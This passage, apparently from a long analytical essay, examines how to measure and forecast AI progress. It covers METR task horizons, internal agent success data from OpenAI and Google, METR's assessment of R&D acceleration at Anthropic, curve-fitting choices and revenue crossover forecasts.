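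These estimates are rougher than those for software. Where a benchmark gave only a model's overall score, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed that the success curve had the average slope from METR's own tasks. This can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. METR also excluded benchmarks from the main analysis when the time humans need for a task was too weakly related to models' success. Fithian notes that this relationship was weak for video understanding. The study therefore covers fields where the method works reasonably well, and a task horizon may have little meaning for some kinds of work.

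Witkin, in a reply published by Transformer, argues that similar trends in other fields do not independently support METR's result. Many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and developers train their models for all of them. These shared problems are a good reason not to count each benchmark as a separate confirmation. They do not explain why horizons differ so much between fields, which is evidence that no single number describes how long a task AI can complete. Naam found that records of work inside AI companies also suggest much shorter horizons than benchmark scores do.

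### The level of the horizon and its growth

For METR's own tasks, a frontier model's horizon is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction. Most of Barry's changes shorten the newest horizons, while counting failed human attempts lengthens them, so it is unclear whether the published figures are too long or too short overall. For other kinds of work, the horizon can differ by a factor of tens.

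The long-run growth rate is much more robust. METR's horizons for the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, released 35 months apart, imply a doubling every 4.6 months. Barry's noise correction shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by more than a third, but lengthens the doubling time only to about 5.0 months.

The recent speed-up is less certain because it depends on fewer doublings. In a note for METR, Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the estimated times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much growth accelerated in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the measured horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months. If METR's times for the longer tasks were twice what people would need, the later horizon would be 160 minutes and the doubling time 6.4 months, close to the original seven months.

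## Records of real work inside AI companies

METR mostly picks tasks that a program can score. AI companies also have records of the jobs their researchers give to agents and how those jobs turn out. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google released figures from such records, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data on the pace of progress. Agents' horizons look much shorter on this work than on METR's tasks, but agents' success rates at OpenAI have risen about as fast as METR's trend would predict.

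### How OpenAI scored delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its tasks are requests that these people made to coding agents during ordinary work between January and July.

OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that reviews the records, to judge whether each task succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would have taken, since nobody had timed a person doing them. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and the graph omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

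Success rates generally rose in several of the task-length groups, but often with human help. In the most recent six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These success rates are not comparable with METR's, because METR's agents work alone.

OpenAI's November 18 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a closer equivalent. Agents' unassisted success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46%. This figure covers only tasks that researchers delegated, not those they chose to do themselves (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

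Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. An agent can therefore succeed at most tasks in one part of a researcher's job and fail at most tasks in another, even when both kinds take a person the same time.

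These figures can be consistent with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, so an agent that needs correcting twice during a three-day job could meet it and still count as a failure in the figures for unassisted work.

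Converting the percentages into odds makes the rise comparable with METR's trend. A 23% success rate is odds of 0.30 to 1, and 46% is 0.85 to 1, so the odds nearly tripled. On METR's curves, where the 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, the horizon must double 1.5 to 2 times to produce that improvement. If the later figure is for October, horizons on OpenAI's work doubled every 3.6 to 4.6 months, close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks.

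Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures that growth by valuing researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. These figures measure input rather than results, since a researcher who runs four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer uses four times as much computing for one result.

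### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

METR gives every model in a comparison the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate to agents. If they increasingly choose jobs that agents do well, measured success will rise even if the agents do not improve.

Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on training-run checks and 25% on inference coding tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If the checks grow from one-tenth of delegated tasks to three-tenths, overall success rises from 30% to 41%. Grouping tasks by length does not remove this effect, because a three-hour check and a three-hour coding job belong to the same group.

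A shift of this kind took place at OpenAI. Research and infrastructure code was the largest use of agents in January. It had grown by August, but technical help and monitoring runs had also increased notably. OpenAI measured agent use in tokens rather than tasks, so the data do not show how large the bias is.

As researchers come to trust agents, they hand over harder jobs, and OpenAI found that delegation of longer and higher-level tasks was becoming more common. Within the two-to-four-hour group, the typical task may have moved toward four hours, or from a clear request to a vague one. If so, success would have risen more slowly than the agents' ability. But people also get better at writing instructions, which raises success without any change in the model.

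OpenAI could measure most of these effects by re-running a fixed sample of past tasks with each new model. Without such a test, the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models themselves improved.

Some of OpenAI's other records do not depend on the classifier. Researchers posted fewer questions to one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. One team stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, although available compute had also grown. Agents are evidently doing work that people used to do, but none of these records measures the agents' task horizon.

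### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Google's data come from the model card released with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used them with OpenAI's data to estimate agents' 80% horizon on real work, meaning the length of task they can complete with 80% reliability. An extrapolation from benchmark scores puts the 80% horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

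| Estimate at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark extrapolation, matched to the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark extrapolation, best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

AI 2027 is a 2025 forecast in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or the extrapolation predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the tidiness of machine-scored tasks.

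Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

Naam lists three objections to the argument: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible.

The benchmark extrapolation converts a model's ECI score into a METR horizon using the relationship between the two in earlier models. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, while METR's horizons doubled every 89 to 131 days, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 3.5 to 5 points. If a model's score is 5 points too high, its horizon could be overstated by a factor of two or more. But a 33-fold overstatement would require a score 17 to 25 points too high, which is more than a year of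 progress. The conversion could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

METR's November tests allow a comparison without the conversion. On the new long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used, recent models including GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, or a working week, presumably at 50% success. OpenAI's records imply a 50% horizon of about two hours, if a curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at the middle of the two-to-four-hour group. The gap is about 19 times, rather than 33, partly because success falls more gradually with task length in OpenAI's records. The 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% horizon in those records, compared with 4 to 6 times in METR's data.

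Anthropic's lead cannot explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's records with an estimate for OpenAI's own model. It may explain part of the ratio of 133, because the extrapolation for the best model is four times the one for OpenAI's model, and agents at a company with better models should complete longer tasks. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so outsiders cannot test whether its researchers see much longer horizons.

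Impossible tasks distort measured horizons most at high success rates. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a fault in a system the agent cannot reach. If more than 20% of tasks were like that, no agent could reach 80%, and every agent's measured 80% horizon would be zero, however capable the agent was. METR's shorter tasks are less likely to be impossible because people complete most of them before METR uses them.

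The next table shows how much a given share of impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizon. It assumes the share is the same at every task length and that the agent's 50% horizon on possible tasks is five times its 80% horizon.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon is too short by | 50% horizon is too short by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| 15% | 5× | 1.5× |
| 19% | 32× | 1.7× |

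If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that would therefore explain almost all of Naam's ratio for OpenAI, but it would leave most of the gap at 50% success unexplained. The true share is probably lower, because impossible tasks also flatten the curve, and OpenAI's curve is about as flat as a 12% share would make it. A 12% share would explain a threefold difference at 80% success, which is still far short of a 33-fold difference.

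Familiarity with the code may matter more than any of these differences. METR's human times come from contractors new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. OpenAI's estimates are for work inside the company, where a researcher usually knows the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates an insider's time, a two-hour task in its records could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. The 19-fold gap at 50% success would then shrink to a factor of between one and four.

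The contractor comparison used repairs to one organization's software, so the range may not apply to AI research. But it shows that Naam's ratios combine a real difference in how well agents perform with a difference in how the two sources measure human time. The insider's time is the better unit for predicting how many hours agents will save a company's staff, and Naam is right that a 40-hour METR horizon does not mean an agent can take over an employee's week.

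The evidence for slower growth is weaker than the evidence for shorter horizons. A constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference in how people's time is measured, shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But June to October is only four months, little more than one doubling at METR's recent rate, and a shift towards delegating harder tasks could hide an improvement of that size. If OpenAI's researchers delegated similar tasks throughout, the rise from 23% to 46% since March suggests fast growth in the horizon near 50% success. Both findings could be right if agents have made more progress on tasks they used to fail than on eliminating the last few failures in short, routine work.

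### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much closer access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

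METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts measure progress on the index in points per year, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year. If each doubling of the task horizon takes the same number of points, doubling the rate of progress would halve the horizon's doubling time.

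| Analysis of index scores since October 2025 | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR gives two possible reasons for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case a comparison across companies would understate its progress.

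Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them.

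The conclusion is stronger than the published evidence alone can support, because the public figures are consistent with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's access and independence are reasons to give the conclusion weight, but other researchers cannot redo the analysis the way they have with task horizons.

METR's finding also concerns the kind of task that Naam considers unrepresentative. Progress on well-specified benchmarks could double while progress on vague, open-ended research rose much less, so the finding does not contradict the short horizons in OpenAI's and Google's records.

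### A one-time jump or a faster trend

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate equals about 23 months of progress at the old rate. The same total could come from a one-time jump worth seven months plus a steady speed-up of only 1.3 times. Both explanations fit the past year equally well, but the following year would bring another 23 months' worth of progress if the rate stayed at 1.9 times, and about 16 if it were 1.3 times.

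Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, is the obvious candidate for a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that it was a one-off, produced by an increase in compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. A developer can bring forward a year's growth in training compute by making one model unusually large. Its next models would then start from a higher level but improve at closer to the old pace.

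In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the results for public models can be read as a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster rise. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The internal models are good evidence against a jump followed by a complete return to the old rate. They are weaker evidence against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, because they are few and cover a short period. METR's lower figure of 1.3 is consistent with that possibility. Testing several more models on an unchanged set of benchmarks would distinguish the two much better than another analysis of the same year.

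### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with the research, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

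If AI is responsible, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing does not speed up, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

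Anthropic employees' informal reports give a similar figure, about 12 times, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Records of code give weaker support. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, assuming each line of code was as useful as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Agents may write longer code for the same job, and code is only part of research.

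The calculation also changes if Anthropic gave its researchers more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong reason to, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. The argument uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

where R&D compute is the computing used for experiments. If only labor increases, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much of it. If both inputs increase together, each needs only to double, and labor then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this growth in computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

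The two attributions are partly answers to different questions. AI indirectly caused some of the gain that Tadepalli assigns to computing if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, but not if the company would have bought it anyway with its rising revenue.

The answer matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its prospectus in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that the company had probably crossed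 it already.

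## Fitting a curve and extending it

Without knowing what drives a trend, a forecaster can extend it by choosing a shape of curve, fitting it to past data and reading its value at a later date. Choosing the shape is the hard part, because several usually fit the past data about equally well but give different forecasts.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The shapes differ in how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. In the table, y is the quantity, t is time and dy/dt is the speed of growth.

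| Shape | Speed of growth | Height at time t | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = k × y | y = A × e^(kt) | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = k × y² | y = 1/(k × (T − t)) | Halves with each doubling |
| Logistic, the standard S-curve | dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L) | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Lengthens as y approaches L |

With time in years, an exponential grows by a factor of e^k each year. A hyperbola grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at date T. Suppose the task horizon is 40 hours and will double in the next 3.6 months. A hyperbola doubles whenever the time left before T halves, so if the growth is hyperbolic, T is 7.2 months away. An exponential with the same first doubling would reach 160 hours by then.

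Superexponential growth can be much milder than that. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If each takes 5% less, they fit into 72 months. Nobody can measure the difference between 5% and 10% from a few years of noisy data, but it doubles the time until the curve reaches infinity.

Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect superexponential growth eventually. An AI that could do any task a human expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so horizons would have to grow superexponentially before such a system could exist. The argument does not show that such a system is coming, or when the acceleration would begin. In a note on limitations for METR (2026), Kwa points out that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project is extremely sensitive to the assumption of superexponential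 growth. Changing it can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

In the logistic equation, L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, t₀, when y is half of L, and slows after that. If E is the value of the exponential that matches the S-curve early on, then y = E/(1 + E/L).

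| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 91% | 91% |

METR's horizon estimates can be off by a factor of two, so a single estimate could not distinguish an exponential from an S-curve until the S-curve was halfway to its ceiling. By then the exponential would have reached the ceiling. At 10× a year, it takes two years to get there from 1% of the ceiling, where the two curves are practically identical.

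*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data pin down the growth rate k but contain very little information about the ceiling L. The reverse is true of data from after the inflection point. Some S-curves grow as pure exponentials until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point cannot reveal where the ceiling is.

Forecasters who fit S-curves anyway tend to put the inflection point close to the present. A study published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. For decades, geologists and economists have predicted that world oil production would soon peak. Oil is finite, so they had good reason to expect an S-curve in the total extracted, but that did not help them predict when production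 would peak.

### METR's comparison of curves

Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of models released between 2019 and early 2025. The exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation, and the other two fitted poorly. To show why, the table below gives the horizon on each curve in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Each curve passes through the horizons of GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes).

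| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Implied horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| METR's measurement | 5.4 minutes |

The team also considered a logistic curve and a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. It rejected both because 12 models were too few to support extra parameters. METR adds that small changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling of a logistic fit.

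Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They minimized errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimized errors in the logarithms. Without logarithms, a 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than missing GPT-4's entire horizon, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

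Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. If that was the halfway point, the ceiling was about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November and was not in the data, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. It better illustrates the problem that Sandberg and colleagues described.

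Superexponential curves are harder to rule out, especially on recent data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to the data on models in Time Horizon 1.1 and finds that all four fit equally well.

| Shape of horizon growth | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, here mildly superexponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
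| Quadratic in the logarithm, superexponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average dates at 50% success. The three growing curves differ by ten months on the nearer milestone and by two and a half years on the farther one. Thomas Kwa replied that METR's data back to 2019 would probably rule out the more extreme shapes. When the post added the older models, the overall fits still scored about the same, but the data had a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

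### A steeper trend since 2024

A kink suggests that the growth rate changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this by prediction, so that a curve doesn't score better merely because it has more parameters. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored each on how well it predicted the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated. They used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's horizons, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

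On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish the current rate. WeirdML showed no speed-up. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

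In Epoch AI's September update of the ECI trend, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the older line in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That initial jump was equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. A single line fitted to all the models would include the jump in its slope.

Sorting models into two groups assumes in advance that reasoning made the difference. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI instead fitted a line with one bend and estimated the date of the bend from the data. For the ECI, the bend fell in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and progress was 90% faster afterward. For METR's horizons, it fell in October 2024, and progress was 40% faster afterward. Progress evidently accelerated during 2024, but the timing is too imprecise to attribute all of the acceleration to reasoning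 models.

The main argument that the faster trend will fade is that compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing as quickly as it has. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and the developer raises that share to 50% over two years while total compute grows 5× a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 35× a year. Once it takes half the total, its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall back toward 5× a year. If the rapid growth in this compute caused the faster progress, progress should slow at about the same time.

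Kwa and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2025, that training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost by capturing the easy gains, but they thought a lasting speed-up more likely. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, judged that the data fitted a single bump at o3 followed by a return toward the older rate. It forecast that task horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

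That slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when horizons measured on METR's new long tasks were still doubling every 3.6 months. The ECI gives a slight hint of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June that no model had beaten by the start of September, while the trend line rose by about 3 points. But a longer gap between records, from December 2024 to March 2025, did not lead to a slowdown. Outsiders also cannot see what share of developers' compute now goes to reinforcement learning, so they cannot tell whether the predicted slowdown is late or not due yet.

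A slowdown would not undo the gains already made. If task horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then returned to the old growth rate, they would stay nearly two years ahead of the old trend.

### Start dates and samples

Before METR built its shortest tasks, it had data only on models from 2023 and 2024. Task horizons doubled about every six months across all these models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. METR concluded that extrapolating from such a short record would not be robust, so it created tasks easy enough to test models going back to 2019.

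Using the longer record made the estimate steadier but could have hidden a real change in the trend. Using all the models, Kwa and colleagues estimated that agents would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029. Using only data from 2024 and 2025, they estimated a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or earlier. They had little confidence in the shorter trend because it included only seven frontier models.

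It has done better so far. A one-month horizon is about two doublings above the 40 hours of November 2026. The horizon would reach one month in mid-2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in early 2028 even at the old rate of 7 months. If the estimated human times were off by a factor of two, these dates would move by only one doubling time.

A forecaster can still go wrong by picking the start date after looking at the chart. Starting where the points turn upward gives the steepest line, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the date this way. Epoch AI's moving cutoff is a fairer test because it checks each curve against models that weren't used to fit it.

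The trend also depends on which models are included. METR and Epoch AI usually fit only models that set a record when released, which suits a question about the best model available. A trend through every release would also include small models, which can score below older ones even when the best models are not getting worse. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, came out in March 2026, eleven months after o3, and scored slightly below it on the ECI. Selecting only record-setting models introduces a bias, however, because some set records partly by luck, and more releases mean more chances to be lucky. Epoch AI repeated its tests on numbered releases from three leading developers and on the best model available each day, and still found the acceleration. The sample made more difference in METR's study of Anthropic, where including other developers' models reduced the estimated speed-up.

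### What an interval covers

Forecasts often come with a 90% interval, and readers tend to assume that it covers everything that could go wrong. Usually it covers much less. For a straight line fitted to n points, the standard error of the line at time t is

s × √(1/n + (t − m)²/S)

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line, m is the average date in the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from m. An interval built from this describes uncertainty about the trend. The standard error for a new data point is larger:

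s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

The extra 1 accounts for the new point's scatter around the line, which should be like that of the old points. More data can make the trend interval very narrow, but the interval for a new point, called a prediction interval, must always include that scatter. Both intervals widen as the forecast moves away from the data.

Epoch AI's ECI chart shows prediction intervals that combine the scatter around the trend with the results of refitting the trend 500 times to resampled scores. For January 1, 2027, the trend line is at 170 points, and the 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 166 to 176, a range equal to nearly nine months of progress.

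Both formulas assume the line continues. An all-things-considered forecast also has to allow for a change in the growth rate, a flaw in the measurements, or a shortage of money or chips, and no formula supplies those probabilities. Kwa and colleagues warn that their interval for the one-month horizon leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. They describe these as "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

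### When Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

In early 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast that fitted an exponential to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates, starting from the date each company first reported $1 billion. The fitted growth rates were 10× a year for Anthropic (90% interval 8–12×) and 3.4× for OpenAI (3.3–3.6×).

If Anthropic's run rate is A and grows by a factor a each year, and OpenAI's is B and grows by b, they are equal when A × a^t = B × b^t. Taking logarithms gives

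t = ln(B/A) / ln(a/b)

At the end of February, Anthropic stood at about $19 billion and OpenAI at about $25 billion. If Anthropic kept growing 10x a year and OpenAI 3.4x, Anthropic would catch up in ln(25/19)/ln(10/3.4) = 0.274/1.079, or about 0.25 years. That would be the end of May, with both companies at about $34 billion.

Starting two months earlier changes the crossover date considerably. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was at $9 billion and OpenAI at about $21 billion, which gives a crossover in mid-October. Epoch AI's published estimate, which used the fitted lines rather than the latest readings, was August 2026, at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

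The crossover came by early April, inside the interval but close to its early end. Anthropic (2026) announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, and Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* (2026) compared this with OpenAI's $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. In August, when both companies were forecast to be at $43 billion, OpenAI was a little above $40 billion, while Anthropic had passed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The OpenAI line was nearly right, and almost all of the error came from Anthropic, whose revenue was about 50% above its line.

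Most of the reasons for caution at the time proved misleading. Epoch AI's newsletter called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because companies growing this fast usually slow down. Investor reports suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2× in 2026 and that Anthropic expected 4× at most. Epoch AI also fitted a line with a bend to Anthropic's revenue, which put growth at 7× a year after July 2025 and delayed the projected crossover with OpenAI to December. Statistical tests moderately favored this line over a straight one, but it gave a worse forecast.

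The crossover date also depends on the accounting. With both companies' revenue counted on a gross basis, they were still almost level at the end of September. This does not explain the forecast's error, since Epoch AI used the published figures throughout, but it does make the overtaking less significant than the headlines implied.

### An end date for every exponential

A calculation by You and Bye extends the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to the absurd point where it equals today's world economy. In August 2026, that revenue was about $100 billion a year, roughly one-thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would reach that point in ln(1,000)/ln 3, or about 6.3 years. They call the calculation very naive. Revenue is not the same as economic output, and an industry that large would change the size of the world economy.

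At the 7.5× annualized pace of early 2026, revenue would equal the whole economy in 3.4 years, and at 2× it would take 10. A forecaster who extends the 2026 pace must therefore expect either a slowdown or an unprecedented upheaval before 2030. Revenue would have to exceed the economy's annual growth long before it equalled the whole economy. On the slower trend, in which revenue triples each year, You and Bye estimate that this point is less than four years away.

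Task horizons have no such ceiling, but the measure eventually loses its meaning. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would pass that length in a little over three years, and METR could not time a person on a task that long.

An exponential forecast should therefore include a date after which the forecaster no longer trusts it. The forecaster has to base that date on physical and financial limits, or on a judgment about how far the measure can be extended and still make sense. Forecasters can't get the date from the curve itself, just as they can't determine the ceiling of an S-curve from early data.

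### Stacked S-curves

Many technologies have grown roughly exponentially for long periods even though each method behind them levelled off. The long trend can be seen as a series of S-curves, with a new method taking over as progress on the old one slows.

Ge and colleagues calculate how a model's ability grows when the effects of different methods multiply. If three methods each double ability every year while they are improving, ability grows 8× a year. When one method levels off, growth falls to 4× a year, then to 2× when the second does, and it stops when the third does. Steady exponential growth therefore needs new methods to arrive about as fast as old ones level off. For the same reason, an S-curve fitted to the latest burst of growth tends to predict a plateau too early, because it leaves out the methods that come next.

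Their version for AI has two parts, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it. When fitted to METR's data, the curve for the first part passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the curve for the second does so in June 2026. Growth should then have been slowing by that autumn, but METR's new tasks showed no slowdown. Perhaps reasoning had more room to improve than the fit implied, or perhaps a newer method had begun to contribute. The theory allows either explanation, which is its main weakness for forecasting. A forecaster who doesn't say in advance what the next method is and when it will arrive can attribute any slowdown to one curve ending and any recovery to a new one starting.

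You and Bye identify the steps in revenue as thresholds of usefulness, such as ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and the improvement in coding agents in late 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's growth surged in 2023 and slowed in 2024. If the pattern repeats, growth should drop sharply once most of the customers who want coding agents have them, and pick up again if AI can take on large projects or office work outside programming. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter fits the predicted drop, though its revenue jumped again in October.

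A revenue forecast depends heavily on whether each model improvement brings its own wave of new customers or all the improvements draw on a single wave, which would level off even if the models kept getting better. The revenue record contains only two clear bursts of growth, three years apart. That is too few to estimate how often bursts occur, so a forecaster has to predict the next one from what causes them.

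## Models that link revenue, compute and capability

Forecasters need a model of what drives the growth to work out what happens if money or chips run short. Most such models contain the loop that You and Bye describe, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for compute, and the compute produces better AI. AI labor adds a faster loop inside this one, because AI systems that help with research can improve their successors before any product is sold.

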